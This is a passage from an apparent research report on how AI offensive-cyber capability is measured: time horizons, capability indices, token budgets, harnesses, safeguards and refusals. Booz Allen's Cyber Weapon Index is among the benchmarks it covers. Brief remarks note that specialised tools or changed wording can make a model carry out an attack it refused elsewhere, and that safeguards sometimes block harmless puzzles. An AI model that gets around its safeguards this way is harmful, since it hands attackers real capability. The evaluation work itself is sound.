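The 80% horizon also depends on how analysts treat tasks that take humans equally long but are not equally hard for a model. Zhao describes an analysis by Moss that gave each task its own difficulty in addition to its length, which changed the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten. Another, by Merlet Echavarría, required a 50% chance that four runs would all succeed. On METR's data, this stricter standard shortened the horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4.

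AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which refers to the time human experts need for a task, not the time the model works. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

The curve also doesn't explain why models fail at longer tasks. A model might run a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every minute a human would need for the task, or longer tasks might tend to be of a harder kind. Zhao proves that different patterns of risk within a task can produce exactly the same curve. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. A model's results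 on the separate parts of a long attack are therefore an unreliable guide to its success at the whole attack.

### Whose working time

All of this assumes that the time a task takes humans is a reasonable guide to its difficulty for an AI model. It was a good guide for the models of 2024. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that they rarely solved a Cybench task that had taken humans a long time without also solving the quicker ones. AISI now calls time horizons inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly but easily completes others that humans find hard.

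Human completion times also depend on who is timed. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues used the times of the fastest teams among hundreds or thousands of competing teams, and a typical professional would need longer. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used these times as the main anchor for estimating other task times, and later agreed that relying on such fast teams might help explain why the resulting horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

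Peters put the 50% horizon of the best models at 6 minutes in June 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) put it at about one hour of a median participant's effort, based on a live hacking competition held in March 2025. The estimates differ about tenfold because the two studies used different tasks, AI agents and humans, so a horizon from one cannot go on the other's trend line.

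Peters (2025) listed further weaknesses of the first study in *extending cyber task horizons*, a plan for a larger one. Each model had only one attempt per task, AI had helped to estimate many of the human times, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions. Lyptus Research carried out the larger study. According to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), Lyptus drew on seven benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym, and had ten security professionals calibrate the time estimates for 291 tasks. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest.

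Peters defends the measure mainly because it is easy to understand. A policymaker who would learn little from a CyberGym score can understand that a model succeeds half the time at tasks of a certain length, and can ask what would happen if that length kept doubling.

### How fast the horizons have grown

Evaluators measure the pace of progress by plotting the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. The curve gives a doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double. The last column of the table converts the doubling time into growth per year.

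| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Over two years, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34.

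The Lyptus series starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model whose horizon was about 30 seconds, according to a chart in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It ends in early 2026 with GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.2 hours. The horizon doubled between eight and nine times in those seven years. The last two models were above both Lyptus trend lines.

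AISI dates its 4.7-month trend from late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. Neither organisation's estimate covers the models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra.

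These estimates are weakest for long tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Within the 2.5-million-token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt and Mythos Preview solved all six. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% requires some failures. If a model rarely fails even on the longest tasks, that length lies somewhere beyond the range of the suite, so AISI's upper error margins for these two models are large.

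Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons. But with the limit, a model's horizon depends partly on its token budget. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its budget from two to ten million tokens. AISI has found that higher limits also change how fast frontier models appear to improve.

METR's software horizons have drawn a similar objection. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks.

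The curves are also based on few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model is responsible for the trend before Mythos Preview. This check cannot detect an error that affects all the models, such as expert estimates that are too high for the longest tasks. The starting date has a larger effect than any one model. The Lyptus data give a doubling time of 9.8 months if the line begins in 2019 and 5.7 months if it begins in 2024.

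METR's software time horizons are an outside comparison because METR uses its own tasks and human timings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling times as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) since 2023. The more recent doubling time, a little over four months, is close to AISI's latest figure for hacking. This agreement makes it unlikely that the rapid growth is specific to one set of hacking tasks, but it does little to establish the exact rate.

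### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory needs no human timings. Exam designers use it to compare students who sat different papers. It gives every student an ability and every question a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

p = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The number a measures how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones.

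Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the actual results. It rates a question as hard if able students get it wrong, and rates students as able if they get hard questions right. A time horizon uses a similar curve but bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) adapted this idea to AI models, and Epoch AI's indices are based on its method. Because developers often don't publish results for individual questions, the method treats a whole benchmark as one question and uses the model's average score on it. This makes it a relative of item response theory rather than a strict application of it.

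An invented example shows how the method can link two models that have only one test in common. Model A scores 73% on test X and 50% on test Y. Model B scores 73% on test Y and 50% on test Z. In this example, a is 1 for every test and the difficulty of X is set at 0.

- A's 73% on X puts its ability at 1, because σ(1) is 73%.
- A's 50% on Y means that Y is exactly as difficult as A is able, so Y also has a value of 1.
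- B's 73% on Y puts B one unit above Y, at 2.
- B's 50% on Z gives Z a difficulty of 2.

The method can now predict results for tests that the models never took. B should score about 88% on X, and A about 27% on Z. These predictions depend on test Y, which both models took. If shared tests did not link the two models, either directly or through other models, the method could not determine their positions relative to each other.

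The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI's general index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index places other models relative to those two. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20.

Real data have many more gaps than the example. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, even after excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their ability estimates still accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The two methods rank models in much the same order, at least for general ability.

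### Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI applied a modified version of this method to its fifteen or so cyber benchmarks and called the result the Cyber-ECI, after its general Epoch Capabilities Index. It then drew a straight line through progress since early 2025 and measured how far above the line new models were. Dividing this distance by the line's slope converts it to months. If the index normally rose by one point a month, for instance, a model seven points above the line would be seven months ahead.

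Mythos Preview's 7-month lead has a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead is therefore good, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

According to Epoch AI, much of the improvement came from large jumps on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. Some of these tests are new, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. If that also happened here, the first model to do well would have been rated somewhat too highly. The maximum score on ExploitGym is uncertain, but Epoch AI's results were not sensitive to it as long as it was at least 50%.

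Benchmarks can use different values of k without distorting the index much, provided that each benchmark uses the same k for every model, because a test scored at pass@12 will appear easier than the same test scored at pass@1. It is harder to correct for some models being tested more than others. Epoch AI's general index takes each model's best score on a benchmark across all the settings in which anyone tested it, so a model tested in more settings has had more chances of a high score.

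How Epoch AI divides the tests affects their weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, although the underlying results are the same. AISI's CTF tasks have a separate entry for each tier, so they probably count for more in the Cyber-ECI than they would as a single benchmark. Epoch AI considered entering each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws separately, but decided against it.

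### When one number is not enough

An index of this kind assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true but assume it for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A separate analysis of much the same data found two main dimensions. One was general capability, and the other, named "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

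Hacking skills could diverge in the same way. If one model were excellent at attacking websites but poor at exploiting memory errors, and another had the reverse profile, their ranking would depend on which kind of test made up most of the index. The Cyber-ECI consists mainly of exploit-development tests, so a model's unusual skill at discovering vulnerabilities would add little to its score. One of its benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, measures defence by having the model write rules for detecting attacks, but the index counts success there as part of the same single ability.

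The assumption matters most where results are missing. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's CTF tasks and simulated networks come from OpenAI's reports on its own models. They compare those models directly, but help to place a Claude or Gemini model only indirectly, through tests that both companies' models have taken. In effect, the method assumes that a Claude model would have done as well on OpenAI's networks as its general level suggests. If developers also tend to publish favourable results, the missing results are not random, and more data of the same kind would not remove the error.

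Indices can also suggest that progress has sped up when it hasn't. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data in which progress was steady. On average, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time. AISI and Epoch AI both found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 above trend, which is some reassurance, but the two findings overlap. The Cyber-ECI includes AISI's CTF tasks, and two of its other benchmarks use results from Lyptus.

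A single model name can refer to more than one version. Epoch AI plots the early version of Mythos Preview separately from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026. AISI found that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the version it had tested before.

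## How budget, harness and safeguards change a score

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench in one run and 87.2% in a later one. The model refused most of the tasks in the first run. Before the second, the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check. A score can also fall short of a model's ability because the model runs out of tokens before it finishes, or lacks tools that a different harness would have given it.

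### What larger budgets add

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to run long attempts. Models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from a mistake, so a larger token budget mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. AISI and Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their own private tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

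The success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success at budget B ≈ success at budget B₀ + g × log₂(B ÷ B₀)

Here g is the gain per doubling. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so g would be about 5.4 percentage points. The formula then gives a score of 17.5% at 10 million tokens. A further 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

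These budgets are affordable for someone with a single target. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. On a few of Irregular's harder challenges, the cost approached $100. Evaluators pay more because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. Irregular suggests they look at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish. As the budget grows, it falls as successes appear, then rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

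In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which scores stop rising as the token budget grows. They used results from ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit, though the researchers set a low bar for improvement, at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

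More tokens don't help with every kind of work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens increased the score by only 0.3 points. On a set of difficult medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work. A model that tests an exploit gets immediate feedback and can try something else if the exploit fails.

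In the cyber tests, the evaluators told each model whether it had completed the task and let it continue if it had not. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, answering repeatedly raised scores by 25 points with this kind of feedback and by 9 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues had no such comparison for the cyber tasks, but gains on those tasks may be smaller for an attacker who can't tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

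### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them. On the CTF tasks, newer models did better on all three, and the gains in reach and reliability were concentrated on the harder tasks.

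Harder tasks also tend to need more tokens. For 78 CTF tasks and 211 METR software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time the task takes a human expert. In both sets, the tokens required rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes an expert twice as long therefore needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied a good deal around this trend.

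A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, which lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's. In an invented example, one model can handle tasks of up to 2 hours, another can handle tasks of up to 12 hours, and the token budget is enough for tasks of up to 4 hours. The budget doesn't affect the weaker model's score, but the stronger model fails every task between 4 and 12 hours, so it appears twice as capable as the weaker one instead of six times as capable.

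When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the 80% time horizon of the leading models also rose, from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task AISI has described in this suite takes only 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

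AISI has estimated that The Last Ones takes roughly 20 hours of expert work, though it gives 14 hours in its paper on the range. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions.

Newer models are not better at everything. AISI found that on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, they did worse than their predecessors.

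The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose after Lyptus gave it five times as many tokens, which is some evidence from outside AISI that a larger token budget raises scores. But an unsigned online summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If so, the model kept its earlier successes and got a second chance at its failures, so some of the increase would come from the extra attempt rather than the extra tokens. Rerunning every task at the larger budget would have separated the two effects.

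### The case for a fixed budget

AISI nevertheless keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. The limit lets it compare a new model with results from earlier years without paying to retest all the old models. Models also still fail often enough under the limit for AISI to estimate a horizon.

The 2.5-million-token limit is fair because every model gets the same resources, but the model that does best under it may not do best with 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models at the same budgets across a wide range and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget, which makes comparisons fair at every point on it. The lower end of the curve shows what someone with little money could do, and the upper end is more relevant to a well-funded group. AISI says it now tests leading models at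 several budgets.

Evaluators also have to decide what to hold equal, because a token from one model can cost many times as much as a token from another. *Beyond Success Rate* limits spending instead of tokens. Its authors first allowed most models $2.10 per attempt on Cybench, then worked out what the same attempts would have scored with a limit of $0.80:

| Model | Score at $0.80 | Score at $2.10 |
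|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, led Claude Opus 4.8 by about 20 points at the lower spending limit and 12 points at the higher one. It could afford to use its tools about 145 times per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus, because each step cost so little. Comparing models at equal spending rather than equal token budgets favours cheap models, but it is probably the more useful comparison for an attacker who pays by the token.

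### What the harness adds

The effect of a harness is hard to measure separately because developers often improve the harness and the model at the same time. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares two published systems on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of puzzles. EnIGMA solved 13.5% of them and D-CIPHER solved 19.0%, or about 40% more puzzles. The survey attributes the difference to the design of D-CIPHER's harness. Both scores are low by current standards, and the size of the effect may be different for today's models.

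Evaluators often choose a simple harness on purpose. AISI does so for its time horizons, for much the same reason that it limits tokens, and accepts that a stronger harness would produce higher scores. The choice matters most for long attacks, where a model has to keep track of many steps. When Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex, the model was good at individual techniques but unreliable at combining them over a long scenario. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* notes that a different harness might be necessary to measure the model's full ability. A harness helps the model keep track of earlier steps, so a poor result on a long scenario may reflect a weakness in the model or the harness.

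The results on token budgets depend partly on the harness, because a model can use 50 million tokens only if the harness lets it continue after it has filled its working memory. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the models. But it found that newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of harness, so the harness cannot account for all of the improvement.

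### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the US consulting firm Booz Allen, introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, which initially ranked 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese. The firm wanted to measure the models without help from surrounding software, so each model controlled a computer directly and issued one command at a time, with no list of tools to choose from and no additional harness.

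The index is the average of two scores:

Cyber Weapon Index = (Vulnerability Research Score + Kill Chain Attainment Score) ÷ 2

For the Vulnerability Research Score, a model looks for flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The targets are a small program in which the testers planted a flaw and a large, widely used program with a real flaw that was not public. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets in an attack on a defended company network, from first contact to full administrative control. Each model attempts the attack with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen checks the result against the network's logs, so an unsupported claim of success earns no credit.

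The table shows a selection of the results:

| Rank | Model | Vulnerability research | Attack progress | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Full control | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Full control | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Movement between machines | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Full control | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Movement between machines | 38 |
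| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | None | 4 |

Averaging the two scores hides large differences. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both have an index of 38, but Muse Spark got much further in the attack and Kimi K3 was better at finding flaws. Claude Mythos led on both measures. With a stolen login it took full control of the network in every attempt, and it was the only model to do so without one.

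Booz Allen then paired a Claude Sonnet model with an attack harness and reports that the combination "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". It concludes that a harness can matter at least as much as the model. The effect would be very large if the model was Claude Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th on its own. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* assumes it was, and describes the harness as closing a 67-point gap.

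The published numbers don't support such a precise claim. Booz Allen gives no score for the Sonnet model with the harness and doesn't say whether it "rivaled" Mythos on the whole index or only in the network attack. This matters because Sonnet 5 scored 0 for vulnerability research. If the harness had raised its attack score to Mythos's 86 and left the other score unchanged, its index would have been 43, a little over half of Mythos's 80. Booz Allen also reports no result for Mythos with the same harness, so the experiment can't show whether the harness narrows the gap between models or raises all their scores.

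Besides making the model more capable, the harness may have made it more willing to attack. Booz Allen warns that a model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out in another with specialised tools or different wording. It doesn't say whether refusals contributed to Sonnet 5's original score.

Booz Allen also doesn't report how many times it repeated each test, and it gives no token budgets or margins of error. Its account of the vulnerability tests is hard to reconcile with its table. The firm writes that models of every kind scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 have a Vulnerability Research Score of 0. It also reports that each of nine frontier models scored zero on the real flaw, then that Anthropic's frontier models identified it. The Next Web noticed this second problem too and suggests that the zeros refer to the scoring and not to every attempt.

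Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. According to The Next Web, it released the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product designed to disrupt attacks by autonomous AI. The firm reports that its defensive methods reduced attackers' success by more than 95%, but nobody has independently verified that figure. The general claim that harnesses matter fits the evidence from AISI and Irregular. The claim that a harness can close most of the gap between a mid-priced model and the best one rests on a single experiment with no published score.

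Booz Allen (2026) updated the index on 28 October. It now covers 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. The update also marks with an asterisk the models that refused to carry out attacks without special authorisation from the developer. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused because Booz Allen did not have that authorisation. Models that refuse attacks may still help to find software flaws, but if a refused attack counts as zero, they cannot score more than 50 on the index, however skilled they are.

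### When a low score records a refusal

The Cybench results in *Beyond Success Rate* show how far refusals can distort a ranking. *Beyond Success Rate* gave each model 117 attempts, three at each of 39 tasks. An attempt ended at the first refusal and counted as a failure. The table divides the attempts by outcome, and the numbers of solved attempts were calculated from the published percentages. The GPT-5.6 results are from before the account passed OpenAI's check.

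| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5 refused every task before using any tools, so its score of 0% contains no information about its hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts it did not refuse. This doesn't prove that it could have solved the rest, since the tasks it accepted may have been easier.

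Luna and Terra are smaller models than Sol. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that, within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller models are better at hacking. After the account passed the check, the order was different:

| Model | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% |

The authors don't attribute all of the change to the check, because OpenAI's systems may also have changed between the two dates. Something other than the check probably did affect the later runs, since Luna's score fell and all three models did worse on a test of defensive skill in which none of them had refused anything. Sol's score on that test dropped from 91.4% to 78.8%. Sol's improvement on Cybench is still far larger than any of these declines.

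The count of refusals is approximate. The researchers' software looked for a block by the provider or for phrases expressing an apology, a policy or an inability to help, so it could have counted a model's admission that it hadn't found the answer as a refusal. Such errors matter most for models with few refusals, such as GPT-5.5. They can hardly explain the results for Sol, which used its tools fewer than two times per attempt on average.

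Developers intend their safeguards to block only some security work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex* describes the aim as allowing authorised research and defence while limiting guidance that someone could use directly in an attack. Research and defence use the same techniques as attacks, so safeguards can also stop a model from attempting a harmless puzzle. Fable 5 scored 88.4% on the defensive test, which asks questions about past attacks.

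### Which version the evaluators test

Many evaluators avoid the problem by testing models with the safeguards off, as AISI and CAISI did with the closed US models in their joint test. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular warns that the result does not directly measure how people could misuse the model with those safeguards in place. Some evaluators report risks both with and without safeguards, as Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) did in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of security tests from Meta.

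Evaluators without special access test what an ordinary customer can get, which can change with the customer's account. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders. The first provides general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. The second provides models with extra cybersecurity training, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that involved avoiding detection, while a version trained for cybersecurity carried it out. A result for one model in a family may therefore be a poor guide to what a person with different access could do.

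For open-weight models, tests with and without safeguards differ less. Booz Allen points out that people can run GLM-5.3-Flash on their own computers, where its developer cannot screen or monitor what they do. A score obtained without safeguards is then close to what any user with suitable hardware could achieve. For a closed model, such a score shows what the developer and its approved partners can do with the model, and perhaps what an outsider could do by getting around the safeguards. Comparing open and closed models without safeguards therefore shows which are more capable, but not which give the public more help with an attack.

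The same caution applies to the harness, the software around a model. Testing models with little or no harness helps to compare them with each other, but attackers can use any software they can find or build. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices and even technical users found the harder CTF tasks very difficult when they had eight hours and used the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots. RAND reports that people with no cybersecurity expertise can now solve all of these tasks with agent software such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The models had also improved in the meantime, so the harness doesn't explain the whole change, but testing the 2025 models as chatbots would have done little to predict what novices could soon do.

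## Do scores follow parameter count?

The premise that hacking ability rises with parameter count can mean any of three things:

- Among models from the same family and generation, the larger one scores higher.
- When models come from different families, the one with more parameters still scores higher.
- Models of the same size score about the same, regardless of when and how their developers trained them.

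In published results, larger models mostly score higher than smaller models from the same family. Size is a much less reliable guide across families, where models of the same size can have very different scores.

### Siblings of different sizes

Open-weight families allow the cleanest comparisons, because their developers publish parameter counts and release the different sizes at about the same time. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 323 CTF tasks. These included 91 at secondary-school level, 192 at university level and the 40 professional-level tasks in Cybench. Every model used the same harness and had one attempt at each task, with a limit of 40 turns.

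The researchers then gave the models extra training for CTF tasks and retested them. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, did the same with different training examples. The table shows the number of tasks each model solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | As released | After Cyber-Zero training | After CTF-Dojo training |
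|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 43 (13.3%) | 75 (23.2%) | 61 (18.9%) |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 65 (20.1%) | 94 (29.1%) | 83 (25.7%) |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) | 103 (31.9%) |

Larger models in the same family solved more tasks in every column. Chance is unlikely to explain the 32-billion-parameter model's lead over the 8-billion one. But as released, the largest model led the middle one by only six tasks, or 1.9 percentage points, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

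Most of the largest model's advantage came from easy tasks. Before the extra training, it solved 28 more tasks than the smallest model, and 22 of these were at school level. On Cybench, the largest and smallest models solved two tasks each, and the middle model solved five. After training, the middle model still did at least as well on Cybench as the largest, solving eight tasks to its seven in one study and matching it at seven in the other. Zhuo and colleagues write that performance "scales predictably with model size". This fairly describes the totals, but the models solved too few Cybench tasks to test the claim there.

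The same order appears in a closed family. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two cheaper versions, mini and nano. They scored 63.9, 58.9 and 47.5 respectively, which the researchers describe as a steady decline with size. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so these scores can show an order but not how much the score changes when the parameter count doubles.

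The overall score also mixes offence with defence, since only two of the eight tests it averages involve attacking. In those two, the model chooses from three kinds of move to take over a simulated network, and its score is the share of machines it controls at the end. In the other six, it must recognise malicious messages and websites, answer multiple-choice questions, and find or repair flaws in code. The table shows the attack scores separately from the overall score. Its last row is a naive baseline, which acts at random in most of the tests and returns the code unchanged in the repair test.

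| Model | Average of the two attack tests | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 16.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.1 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.2 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 12.5 | 38.3 |
| Naive baseline | 20.8 | 43.8 |

GPT-4.1 scores 50 points higher than nano in the attack tests but only 16 points higher overall. Among Meta's open-weight Llama models, the 70-billion-parameter version also scores far higher than the 8-billion one at attacking. The four weakest models, including nano, all did slightly worse than random moves, so their attack scores can't show whether an 8-billion-parameter model is better at hacking than a 1-billion one.

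Two OpenAI models reversed the expected order. The cheaper o1-mini took control of half of the machines in both networks, whereas o1-preview took control of about a sixth. This is weak evidence because the published overall scores for these two models don't match the average of their eight test results, so the data may contain an error.

A small change to the prompt can also affect a score as much as switching to a smaller model in the same family. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before each action, GPT-4o's average in the attack tests rose from 56.3 to 73.3, but the larger Llama 3.1's fell from 61.1 to 44.5. Both changes are about as large as the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Refusals can reverse the order of the models entirely, as they did for the three GPT-5.6 models on Cybench before the researchers' account passed OpenAI's check.

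### Models from different families

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index ranks models from many developers under the same conditions, so it may be suitable for comparing them by size. The table lists the scores and parameter counts of three open-weight models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Vulnerability research | Attack progress | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 38 | 38 | 38 |
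| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 0 | 34 | 17 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Larger models scored higher, whichever parameter count one uses, but the relationship is far from proportional. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-397B and scored only four points more for its progress through the network.

Other models in the index fit the pattern less well. Kimi K3 was the first open model of its size, so GLM-5.2 is presumably smaller. Yet GLM-5.2 got further in the network attack, with 47 points to Kimi K3's 38, and their overall scores differ by one point. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the lighter V4-Flash both scored 34 for attack progress, although V4-Pro at its best moved between machines, while V4-Flash got no further than initial access.

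The vulnerability research score, which makes up half of the index, doesn't help compare the weaker models. All eight models that Booz Allen ranked from 11th to 18th scored zero on it, including both Qwen models in the table, so their index is half of their attack score, rounded. These zeros don't show whether Qwen3.5-397B is much better than Qwen3.6-35B at finding flaws or no better at all. The group also includes Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model of unknown size, so a score of zero doesn't establish that a model is small.

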